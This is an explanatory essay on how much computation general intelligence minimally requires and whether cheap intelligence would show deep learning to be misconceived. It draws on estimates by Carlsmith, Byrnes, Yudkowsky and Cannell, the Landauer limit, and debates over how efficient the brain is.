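# The least computation that general intelligence needs, and what a cheap route to it would mean for deep learning

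## What it means for intelligence to have a computational cost

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out the range of intellectual work that people do. A computer program with that ability would have to perform some amount of computation, and nobody knows how small that amount could be. Published guesses range from the capacity of a 1982 desktop computer chip to far more than most estimates for the human brain. The answer matters for deep learning, the method behind the leading AI systems of the 2020s. Developers train large neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers) on large bodies of data, and much of the improvement has come from using more computation. If general intelligence could run on an old home computer, today's data centres might be a wasteful way to reach it, but developers might also need them to find out how to write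 such a program.

Researchers usually count computation in floating-point operations. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Comparing a total in FLOP directly with a rate in FLOP/s would be like comparing a distance with a speed. Because the numbers are large, most writers use a shorthand in which 1e15 means 1 followed by 15 zeros, or a thousand trillion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e15 is two orders of magnitude above 1e13.

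### Running, training and discovery

A child who knows long division needs about a minute to divide 8,736 by 24. The child spent some weeks of school learning the method. Mathematicians took many centuries to invent it and the place-value numerals it relies on.

An intelligent program has three costs. Its running cost is the computation per second that the finished system needs to think at human speed. Its training cost is the total computation it uses to learn before it is competent. Its discovery cost is the computation and research used to find the design. For a person, the running cost is the computation an adult brain does in a second of work, the training cost covers childhood and education, and the discovery cost covers evolution.

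The phrase "at human speed" matters in the first of these definitions because a slower machine could in principle run the same program, given enough memory. A machine with a thousandth of the required rate would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking.

The ratio of the computation used in training to the computation used in running can differ enormously between kinds of system. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the adult brain then uses in a year of engineering. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), Byrnes cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky that puts the same ratio at several hundred million, which he takes to be an extrapolation from large language models. Byrnes has no good explanation for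 the gap. He mentions one that he attributes to Carl Shulman and only partly believes, which is that a human-sized brain might keep benefiting from learning for millions of years, but early humans died of other causes long before that. A system that needs little computation to run doesn't necessarily need little to train, and most claims that intelligence needs little computation are about running it.

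### Operations, memory, energy and data

Computation is only one of the resources a thinking machine needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts only FLOP/s and calls this a key limitation of his analysis. Even a processor that does arithmetic very quickly sits idle if it cannot store the information it needs or fetch it in time.

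Memory and operations can partly substitute for each other. A person who has memorized the multiplication tables can recall seven times eight instead of adding eight repeatedly. A program that stored a reply for every situation it might meet would do almost no arithmetic but need an impossible amount of storage. A minimum number of operations therefore means little without a limit on memory. Carlsmith sets one by assuming enough of the other resources to keep the processor busy, but not an unrealistic abundance of them. Earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rated machines and animals on separate axes for the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour.

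Fetching information from memory also takes time. Byrnes quotes the researcher Jacob Cannell's figures for graphics chips from about 2022, which could do up to 1e15 low-precision operations per second but read only about 1e12 bytes per second from memory. A program that needs new data from memory for each operation would leave nearly all of that processing speed unused. The brain largely avoids this problem because its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, both store information and help process it.

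Energy and data are measured separately from computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts and a high-end graphics card on several hundred, so a card that matched the brain's computation would still draw many times the power. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games, as Carlsmith notes. At an hour a game, a person playing without sleep would need about 570 years to play that many.

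### Upper and lower bounds

The minimal computational cost of general intelligence is the least computation with which any possible program could be generally intelligent. Any generally intelligent system that engineers build will use at least that much. But the possible programs include ones that nobody will ever write, so engineers may never reach the minimum. Similarly, opening a safe with a ten-digit code takes only ten key presses, but a thief who doesn't know the code and tries one per second could need more than 300 years to find it.

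The same gap appears in the boldest claims about old hardware. In remarks that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could get general intelligence to run on an Intel 286 chip, while humans, perhaps after centuries of work, might get no lower than a home computer from 1995. Byrnes guesses that a 2023 gaming PC would probably be enough. He thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save many orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with scale. In that case, the methods in use would need far more computation than the minimum for years at least.

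An upper bound is an amount known to be enough, and one working example proves it. Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain the limits of such an example in his shorter summary for Open Philanthropy. Suppose a town wants a brick bridge and knows of only one bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but counting them doesn't show how many fewer would do. If the bridge is steel, someone first has to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is like the steel bridge. It shows that 20 watts and a kilogram or so of tissue can support human intelligence, but it does not run on FLOP, so any bound in FLOP/s based on the brain depends on an uncertain conversion.

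Upper bounds can also be far above the minimum. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software emulator struggled to make one run in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC. Yet less accurate emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Anyone who had seen only the faithful emulator would have overestimated the clock speed needed to play the games by a factor of more than a hundred.

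A lower bound is an amount of computation below which success is known to be impossible. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is strictly required. The second is much harder because the proof has to cover every program, including those nobody has thought of. Such proofs exist for simple tasks. For example, finding the tallest of 30 people by comparing them two at a time takes at least 29 comparisons, because 29 people have to be eliminated and each comparison eliminates at most one. General intelligence has no comparably exact description, so proposed lower bounds usually apply to some part of what a person does. Byrnes reports such an argument against the 286: a program that handles live video must do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and this already exceeds the chip's clock speed. The arithmetic is correct,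 since video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels per second, and the chip could execute only a few million instructions in that time. But the argument rules out only programs that must process full video. A program could sample a small part of the picture or do without sight altogether, since blind people are generally intelligent.

### The main figures side by side

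Old and new computers are hard to compare because ratings for old ones usually count instructions rather than floating-point operations. An instruction may add two numbers, or it may only move one or jump to another part of the program. The Intel 286, introduced in 1982, executed roughly 1 to 3 million instructions per second, depending on the model and the test, and needed a separate chip to do floating-point arithmetic in hardware. Moravec gives 30 million instructions per second for personal computers of 1995, though faster ones were on sale. Intel measured the 66-megahertz Pentium at 101.2 million instructions per second but only 14.7 million FLOP/s, and an older 486 chip with the same clock speed at 51.6 million and 3.1 million (*Pentium Approaches RISC Performance*, Microprocessor Report). Slater (1995) described the Pentium's success with consumers as particularly striking, so the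 Pentium fairly represents the upper end of the home market that year.

| Machine or estimate | Operations per second | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 286 (1982) | about 1e6 to 3e6 | Instructions |
| Home computer of 1995 | about 3e7 to 1e8 | Instructions; in FLOP/s, about 3e6 to 1.5e7 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card | 8.3e13 | FLOP, as given by Byrnes |
| Human brain | roughly 1e13 to 1e17 | FLOP judged enough to match its abilities, from Carlsmith's modelling of signals between cells |
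| Metaculus median, January 2023 | 3e17 | FLOP forecast for human-level AI, as reported by Byrnes |

The first and last rows differ by about eleven orders of magnitude. The gaming graphics card falls near the bottom of the range for the brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 1e21 is needed below 10 percent.

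The last row is a median from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters disagreed widely. A later reading of what appears to be the same question, *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (2019), has a median of 1.6e17 from 126 forecasters. The middle half of the forecast runs from 3.5e14 to 5.4e19, a factor of about 150,000, with 7 percent of the probability below 1e12 and 4 percent above 1e26.

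Training totals are amounts of computation, not rates. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. The GPT-3 figure is the product of the model's 175 billion adjustable numbers, the 300 billion fragments of text it trained on, and the roughly six operations that training takes for each number on each fragment. A single RTX 4090 at full speed would need about 115 years to do as many operations as GPT-3's training, and about 190,000 years for Grok 4's.

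### How much ability

The last three rows of the table describe different achievements. Carlsmith asks what would match the brain on any cognitive task it can perform. Byrnes asks for a system that can invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. The Metaculus question has a lower bar. According to a summary of its terms, Aguirre, the physicist who wrote it, would accept any of three systems running at roughly human speed: an emulation of a whole brain, a machine that passes a strong Turing test (in which expert judges cannot tell it from a person in conversation), or a system that reaches parity with human intelligence. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reproduces one test of parity from another Metaculus question, in which the machine sits a two-hour exam alongside three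 graduate students.

Byrnes considers 1e14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for a von Neumann-level AI. That is about three and a half orders of magnitude below the forecasters' median for passing the Metaculus test, even though the test is an easier goal. He tentatively suggests that a very large language model of the existing kind might pass the test by brute force, while a von Neumann-level AI would require new ideas, which might make the program smaller.

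If any program that does von Neumann's work can also pass the easier test, the least computation needed for the easier test cannot exceed the least needed for the harder one. The Metaculus and Byrnes figures can be in the reverse order because they concern methods that people will have found by a certain date. The Metaculus forecast is for five years after the first demonstration, and Byrnes allows three years after the method becomes widely known.

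The choice of tasks matters as much as the required level of performance, because how hard a task is for people is a poor predictor of how much computation it needs. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, pointed out that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person, though chess once seemed to be among the highest forms of human thought. Byrnes's rough check supports this. A superhuman chess network probably has fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, though nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a mind no cleverer than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outdo people at both.

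## The argument that cheap intelligence would show deep learning to be misconceived

Yudkowsky made his remarks about the 286 and the 1995 home computer in late 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, a researcher on AI governance. They were discussing whether governments could control AI by controlling computer chips. Ngo asked how far better algorithms could stretch existing hardware, and cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement over seven years. Yudkowsky replied with his remark about the 286, adding that the mind a superintelligence put on it might have less fine motor control. Ngo then narrowed the question to what human researchers could do in about a decade. Yudkowsky gave no figure for a decade, but named the 1995 home computer as the point where human ingenuity might level off. He didn't know whether getting fairly close would take more like a hundred years or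 a thousand.

Yudkowsky offers no calculation for either claim, and Byrnes says in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that he knows of no written justification for them. The claims also don't match an extrapolation of the trend that Ngo cited. If a gaming graphics card were already enough, a 44-fold gain every seven years would bring the requirement down to a 1995 Pentium in about 29 years, far sooner than Yudkowsky's century. Yudkowsky seems to expect progress to slow as the requirement approaches a minimum, which he guesses is a 1995 computer.

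John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, had made a similar claim years earlier. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that "the computers of 30 years ago", which would be those of 1977, "were fast enough" and that people lacked only the knowledge to program them. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, AI laboratories used machines that executed just under a million instructions per second for almost all of the 1970s. If McCarthy had those machines in mind, his claim was about as bold as the one about the 286. It was bolder in one respect, because he meant programs that people might write rather than programs written by a superintelligence.

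### The missing step

Neither McCarthy nor Yudkowsky uses these claims as a complete argument against deep learning. In numbered steps, such an argument would run as follows:

1. A generally intelligent program could run on very little computation, such as a 1995 home computer provides.
2. Deep learning needs vastly more computation to reach the same ability.
3. Therefore, deep learning rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence.

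The conclusion needs another premise, that any method using vastly more computation than necessary must rest on a mistaken idea of the task. McCarthy comes close to stating this premise. When computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, he writes, their designers "lack understanding of the intellectual mechanisms required to do the task efficiently". But lacking understanding is different from believing something false. Bakers, for example, made good bread for thousands of years without knowing what yeast was.

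Byrnes illustrates the gap in the argument with two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly, which takes a few clock cycles. Or the laptop can simulate the chip of a pocket calculator, transistor by transistor, as that chip multiplies them. The simulation has to track the changing states of thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors, so it is slower by orders of magnitude, but it gives the same correct answer. Its user needn't have any mistaken belief about arithmetic, or any belief about how multiplication works.

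The Super Nintendo emulators fit the missing premise even less well, because the slow program had the more accurate model of the console. According to *emulation accuracy* (2017), an article from the mGBA emulator project, the popular but inaccurate ZSNES failed entirely on a few games. Byrnes adds that the fast emulators generally needed patches for particular games. They saved computation partly by giving up generality. The most extreme program simulated every transistor of very old games. In 2011 it could not run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computer on sale.

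These cases refute the general rule that waste implies a mistaken idea, but they don't show that deep learning is sound. Someone who simulates a calculator chip already knows that the chip multiplies correctly, whereas nobody has a comparable guarantee that a larger neural network will think as generally as a person.

The first two steps must also refer to the same kind of computation. The claims about old computers concern running a finished program, while the largest figures for deep learning are training totals. Running GPT-3 takes only about two operations per adjustable number for each fragment of text. At three fragments a second, roughly the pace of speech, that is about 1e12 FLOP/s. This is still some 70,000 times what Intel measured for the 66-megahertz Pentium, and GPT-3 falls well short of general intelligence. A comparison with training would suggest a much larger gap.

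### How the requirement depends on knowledge

Yudkowsky's own account of computation and intelligence doesn't depend on the missing premise. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines a debate with Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky objects that the date depends on three things, and that Moravec could graph only one of them.

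Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, and let K(t) be what people know by then about cognition and algorithms. Let R(K) be the computing power needed to create general intelligence with knowledge K. People can create it once H(t) is at least R(K(t)). Moravec had good data on H. Progress in K is much harder to measure, and Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about R. He is confident only that the requirement falls over time, because knowledge of how to build AI accumulates.

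The 286 is then a guess about R given what a superintelligence would know, and the 1995 home computer is a guess about R given the most that people might ever learn. The fit is loose, because R covers creating a system and the remarks were about running one. If the guesses are right and today's methods need a data centre, people still have an enormous amount to learn, but it does not follow that what they know now is wrong.

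Yudkowsky also gives two reasons why a mind could need less computation than a brain. One is that chips can do things that neurons can't. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second has to be finished in about a hundred successive steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of successive steps a second, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel jobs in turn. A slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because many steps need the result of the step before.

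Limiting how many steps a machine can take in sequence can greatly increase the computation it needs. To find one name in an alphabetical list of a billion, a program can check the middle name, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 30 comparisons. A machine with time for only three successive steps could find it by making 999 comparisons at once in each step, or about 3,000 in total. With time for a single step, it would need nearly a billion. Yudkowsky similarly argues that, because synapses are noisy, a brain would need more of them to add two 16-bit numbers exactly than a chip needs transistors.

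Yudkowsky's other reason is that biology is inefficient, especially at complicated things it started doing recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, may come close to perfect energy efficiency, but it is over 1.5 billion years old. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, although researchers disagree about how far the brain is from that limit and what the gap means. He adds that neurons are much older than the mental "software" for general intelligence, and concludes that the software isn't even 1 percent efficient.

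Both reasons make it plausible that some program could match a person with less computation than a brain uses, but they support the claim about 1995 much less strongly. Carlsmith's range for the brain is six to ten orders of magnitude above the Pentium's measured FLOP/s, and software that is 1 percent efficient accounts for only two of them. The list example also doesn't show how much of human thought resembles looking up a name. Byrnes expects smaller savings. He guesses that leaving out work an artificial scientist doesn't need, such as processing smells, would save perhaps a factor of two. He allows perhaps another factor of 100 for programming the brain's methods directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out, but says he hasn't justified that number.

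### The record of methods that use more computation

The best-known case for the opposite view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Most researchers worked as if the available computation would stay the same, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available.

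Sutton and McCarthy drew nearly opposite lessons from computer chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Sutton recalls that this dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game, and he calls them poor losers for dismissing the result as brute force. McCarthy thought the competitions had spoiled chess as a subject for science. He wrote that it was as if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies to win races. He predicted that once researchers understood how people play, they could write human-level programs that did far less computation.

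Go provided a clearer test of McCarthy's diagnosis. In 2007 he called the weakness of Go programs scandalous and said they lacked a mental skill that people use, which is to divide a position into smaller ones, analyse each separately, and then work out how they interact. Less than ten years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, though DeepMind had not written this procedure into the program. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, which is the kind of progress one would expect from Sutton's lesson. But computation alone had not been enough. As Yudkowsky points out, the techniques that worked for chess had failed at Go, and the field needed new ones.

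Moravec offers evidence from many more tasks. He writes that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about a million instructions per second. Laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. From 1990 the power available to these programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. During those years programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks at 50 million instructions per second and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The same run would have taken nearly five years on the machines of the 1970s and 1980s.

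The economist Robin Hanson raised a good objection in a comment published with Moravec's essay. Moravec's main examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought them limited by computer speed. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs contained. Even if progress tracks hardware in the first group, it may not in the second. Moravec answered that AI had gone without faster machines mainly because of money, but he also blamed McCarthy and others for teaching generations of students that more power was unnecessary.

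Yudkowsky reads the history of neural networks differently from Sutton and Moravec. For a long time, he says, large networks with many layers didn't work, because the signals used to adjust them grew far too large or shrank to almost nothing as they passed through the layers. He credits a new training technique from around 2006 with drawing attention to the problem and setting off modern deep learning. Ngo was not convinced and thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. If Yudkowsky is right, the extra computation became useful only after somebody had the necessary idea.

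This history covers the methods people have found, at the prices they paid for computers. It would look the same if a brilliant program for a 1995 PC were possible but undiscovered. It is also unclear how far the pattern extends. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, reprints Sutton's essay and asks for what range of problems its lesson still holds.

### What "misconceived" could mean

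Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "misconceived" means. If it means that deep learning is wasteful engineering, the conclusion follows from the first two steps almost by definition. This is also the mildest criticism, since wasting computation can be a sensible choice. Moravec observed that on computers running a million instructions per second, the best vision programs were finely hand-crafted, while at a hundred million, learning programs could set their many parameters better than overworked programmers could. On the faster machines, extra computation replaced human effort. A developer also has little reason to stop using a program that works but needs a lot of computation if they don't know of one that needs less.

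A much harsher charge is that deep learning will never reach general intelligence, however large the networks become. Finding another program that needs much less computation would not be evidence for this. The calculator simulation uses far more computation than it needs and still gets the answer. Yudkowsky did doubt in 2021 that a larger version of the GPT design would match people, but that was because he thought GPT-3's thinking was shallow. He also admits, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that AlphaGo and the early GPT models scaled and generalized better than he had led himself to expect.

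A method that uses a lot of computation might even be the way to find a program that needs little. In 1998 Moravec imagined big computers at a factory learning from large bodies of data and distilling the results into efficient programs for robots with modest processors. Byrnes reports that, according to conventional wisdom in machine learning, training a large network and then compressing it gives better results than training a small one from the start.

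The accusation that deep learning rests on a wrong theory of intelligence raises a deeper disagreement about which part of thinking is hard. In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy imagines a future textbook on how to build AI. He says its hardest chapter will be on why nobody worked it all out 200 years earlier, since the subject is only what lies "on the surface of our minds". Moravec called this approach a giant mistake. He thought that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires trillions of operations per second and a vast store of knowledge. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only general methods for discovering them.

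A working mind on a 1995 computer would be strong evidence against Moravec's figure, but it would not by itself show whether Sutton was right. It would count against his advice if the program consisted of a few simple, hand-written ideas about space, objects and other people. But the program might instead be a very efficient general method for learning, which would fit his advice.

The remaining charge is that deep learning is a poor way to learn. Yudkowsky comes closest to making it when he says that training massive networks with even more massive amounts of gradient descent is probably not the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. This could be true even if the best possible program needed much more computing power than a 1995 computer has. Whether a program that needs little computation would support the claim depends on how the program got its knowledge.

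If the program started out knowing almost nothing and learned on the Pentium for 20 years, it could use about 1e16 FLOP, roughly a thirty-millionth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A program that became as capable as an adult with so little computation would show that deep learning wastes nearly all of its training computation. But a superintelligence writing a program for a 286 could include most of the knowledge from the start, and the 286 would not have to do the computation needed to acquire it. The program would still have to learn new subjects, as any general intelligence must, but it would not need to learn everything from scratch. McCarthy expected that a "child machine", which learns from experience and reading, would eventually work. He did not say whether a computer from the 1970s could have run one.

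## What physics limits, and what it leaves open

Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. His estimate refers to the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. This limit is the least energy that a brain, chip or other device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information (a single 0 or 1). Getting from this energy limit to an amount of computation takes further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

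### The price of erasing a bit

Imagine a memory that consists of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0, whatever it was before. To do this, lift out the partition, so that the molecule can be anywhere, and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. The molecule keeps hitting the piston and resists it with an average pressure of kT/V, where V is the volume still open to it. Adding up the work done while the volume halves gives

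kT × (ln V − ln(V/2)) = kT ln 2

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.693. The molecule ends up no hotter than it began, so all of this energy leaves the box as heat.

Any device that resets a bit of memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Resetting turns two possible states of the memory into one, but under the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the memory and its surroundings together cannot shrink. The surroundings must make up the difference by absorbing the heat. At body temperature (310 kelvins), the minimum is about 3e-21 joules per bit.

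This form of the formula covers a special case. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, says that Landauer assumed two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature. In the modern version, the minimum is kT multiplied by the fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state is. If a memory cell holds a 0 99 times out of 100, resetting it removes only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty and can take as little as 8 percent of the minimum energy for a cell equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1. Real devices use more than the minimum because they also lose energy to friction and similar effects.

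### What a 20-watt brain could pay for

A brain uses about 20 joules a second. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3e-21 joules, so the brain cannot erase more than about 7e21 bits a second.

Carlsmith converts this into arithmetic operations in his summary for Open Philanthropy. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping one 8-bit result loses about 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do about 1e21 such operations a second. Existing multiplier circuits also discard many intermediate results, so an ideal computer using their designs could do only about 1e19.

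These numbers are upper limits on how much the brain could compute. They don't measure how much it actually computes, and they don't set a minimum for the computation that intelligence needs.

The calculation does not strictly establish even a ceiling. Carlsmith notes that the brain may not do anything resembling floating-point arithmetic. A process that erases few bits in living tissue might take many operations to imitate on a chip. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that the calculation is legitimate as a first rough bound, though no physics journal would publish it. He thought a rigorous version would need a large research project, because the brain takes in new information while it works, many of its bits are correlated, and its surroundings are not at one temperature. Still, he considered the rough bound a serious problem for anyone who believes that replicating the brain's computation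 takes far more than 1e22 FLOP/s. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not conflict with the view that a 286 is enough.

### How far chips could improve

The same limit can be used to estimate how much more efficient chips could become. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from about 3e20 erasures per joule. It allows 10 erasures for each 8-bit operation, 8 for the lost input and a couple for intermediate steps, which gives 3e19 FLOP per joule. Chips at the time performed about 1e13 FLOP per joule, roughly three million times (6.5 orders of magnitude) below this limit.

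If a program needed 1e15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, its arithmetic would draw about 100 watts on 2025 chips. At the physical limit, it would draw about 30 microwatts, less than two millionths of what the brain uses.

Nobody knows how to build such a chip. Forethought presents the estimate as a rough research note. It cites Epoch AI's finding that the existing approach to chips could improve about 200-fold, which would bring the 100 watts down to half a watt. The remaining four orders of magnitude would need a different technology.

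The allowance of 10 erasures per operation is also an optimistic assumption about future hardware, because it leaves out the energy needed to bring the numbers to the circuit. According to figures that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* takes from a review by Dally and colleagues, adding two 32-bit numbers uses about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 1e-15 joules), while fetching them from memory can use 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much.

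### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate takes in two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the input can't be recovered from it. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its input. One well-known example takes in three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate returns it to 0.

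A long program built from such gates would fill its memory with intermediate results. To clear them without erasing anything, the machine can copy its final answer into blank memory and then run the program backwards until only the input and the answer are left. This roughly doubles the number of operations, but in principle each operation can use arbitrarily little energy.

Carlsmith reports that, in theory, arbitrarily complicated computations seem possible with very few erasures and a manageable increase in computation and memory. Wolpert is much more sceptical. He told Open Philanthropy that reusing a machine requires returning it to its starting state, which means erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, and that this cancels the savings. Running the program backwards seems to answer half of this objection, since it removes the stored results without erasing them. The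 machine must still erase the question and the answer, but for a program that does a trillion operations on a thousand-bit question, that would be a tiny fraction of the erasing otherwise needed.

The practical obstacles are more serious. Jacob Cannell lists several in a summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Reversible computers would have to be much larger or slower, and they would be very sensitive to noise. An ordinary computer removes small errors by resetting its signals at every step, but in a reversible computer they accumulate, and clearing them uses energy that the design was meant to save. Cannell remarked elsewhere that the field consists roughly of one researcher, Mike Frank, and some graduate students.

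### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky bases his half-a-million figure on the thousands of ions (charged atoms) that brains pump in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre so that it can carry another signal. Cannell quotes the passage in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and says that Yudkowsky is "completely out of his depth". Cannell had already argued the opposite at length in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), where he concluded that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the energy limit for a machine of its size.

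In Cannell's view, a great deal depends on which of them is right. If brains are six orders of magnitude short of the practical limit, hardware could improve about a millionfold after the first machine matches a brain. If brains are already near the limit, most of the possible improvement will have been made by then.

Cannell's argument begins with the errors that heat causes. Heat can flip a bit by accident, so a device has to hold each bit in place with enough energy to prevent this. He measures this energy in electronvolts, each 1.6e-19 joules. At 0.02 electronvolts, roughly the Landauer limit, a bit would be wrong 49 percent of the time, which makes it useless. At 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate is about 1 percent. Highly reliable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit.

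In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) objected that a device needn't lose all the energy it uses to hold a bit. DaemonicSigil pointed to a paper by Frank, which Cannell himself cites, explaining that a machine can recover part of this energy when it erases the bit. The machine has to lose only kT ln 2, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replied that every conventional computer loses all of this energy, and that Frank was describing hypothetical reversible machines.

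A synapse strengthens or weakens a signal, which Cannell treats as a multiplication. The size of a flow of charged particles represents the result. A flow that averages N particles typically varies at random by about the square root of N, so it can represent only about that many distinct levels. An 8-bit number has 256 levels, so representing one takes about 256 squared, or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 6,500 electronvolts. Cannell rounds the number of particles up to 100,000 and notes that this matches estimates of how many ions enter the receiving cell in a typical transmission.

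DaemonicSigil answered that no law of physics requires multiplication to work this way. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less. Cannell called this nonsense because it ignores the energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires inside any multiplier people could build.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. Cannell admits that this may look arbitrary, and that direct estimates for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, average around 5 bits. By the same arithmetic, a 5-bit synapse needs only about 1,000 particles. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so the total would fall by much less. A commenter on the prize announcement asked how a synapse could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit when each signal uses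 about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, which the cell then has to collect again. Cannell said that the synapse also stores the strength of the connection and adjusts it during learning, which takes more precision than passing on a signal. The commenter didn't accept that this explained the need for so many molecules. Neither could point to a measurement of how much precision the brain needs.

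Cannell's argument about wiring attracted the most technical criticism. He models a wire as a chain of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's worth of energy to pass a bit to the next. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre of wire, which fits real chips well, and about 0.1 to 1 watt for all the wiring in a brain.

DaemonicSigil objects that moving a bit is not the same as erasing it. A hard drive drifting through empty space carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss. Cannell had already rejected both as impractical, in the case of light because its wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the short connections inside a chip.

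Byrnes went further and rejected the chain of tiles. In an example reprinted in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he imagines a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals cross the wire so quickly that the voltage rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. No part holds a different bit from the rest, so no bits need erasing from one nanometre to the next. Another contestant, spxtr, calculated that a certain 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data for about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times below the lower of Cannell's figures. Cannell answered that the tiles should be longer for larger wires, and that the model then gives the right values for such cables too. But if the tile length depends on the wire, the model describes particular wires rather than a limit on all of them. The contest's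 organiser, a self-described layman who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ended up much more sceptical and called the tile model probably invalid.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* mainly argues that Cannell presented engineering difficulties as laws of nature. The second law of thermodynamics has survived every revolution in physics, but a claim that superconducting wires are impractical could prove false next year. Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computation by machines that erase information as they work. He did not think this weakened his case, because the scenario he wanted to refute involved an AI running on ordinary graphics chips.

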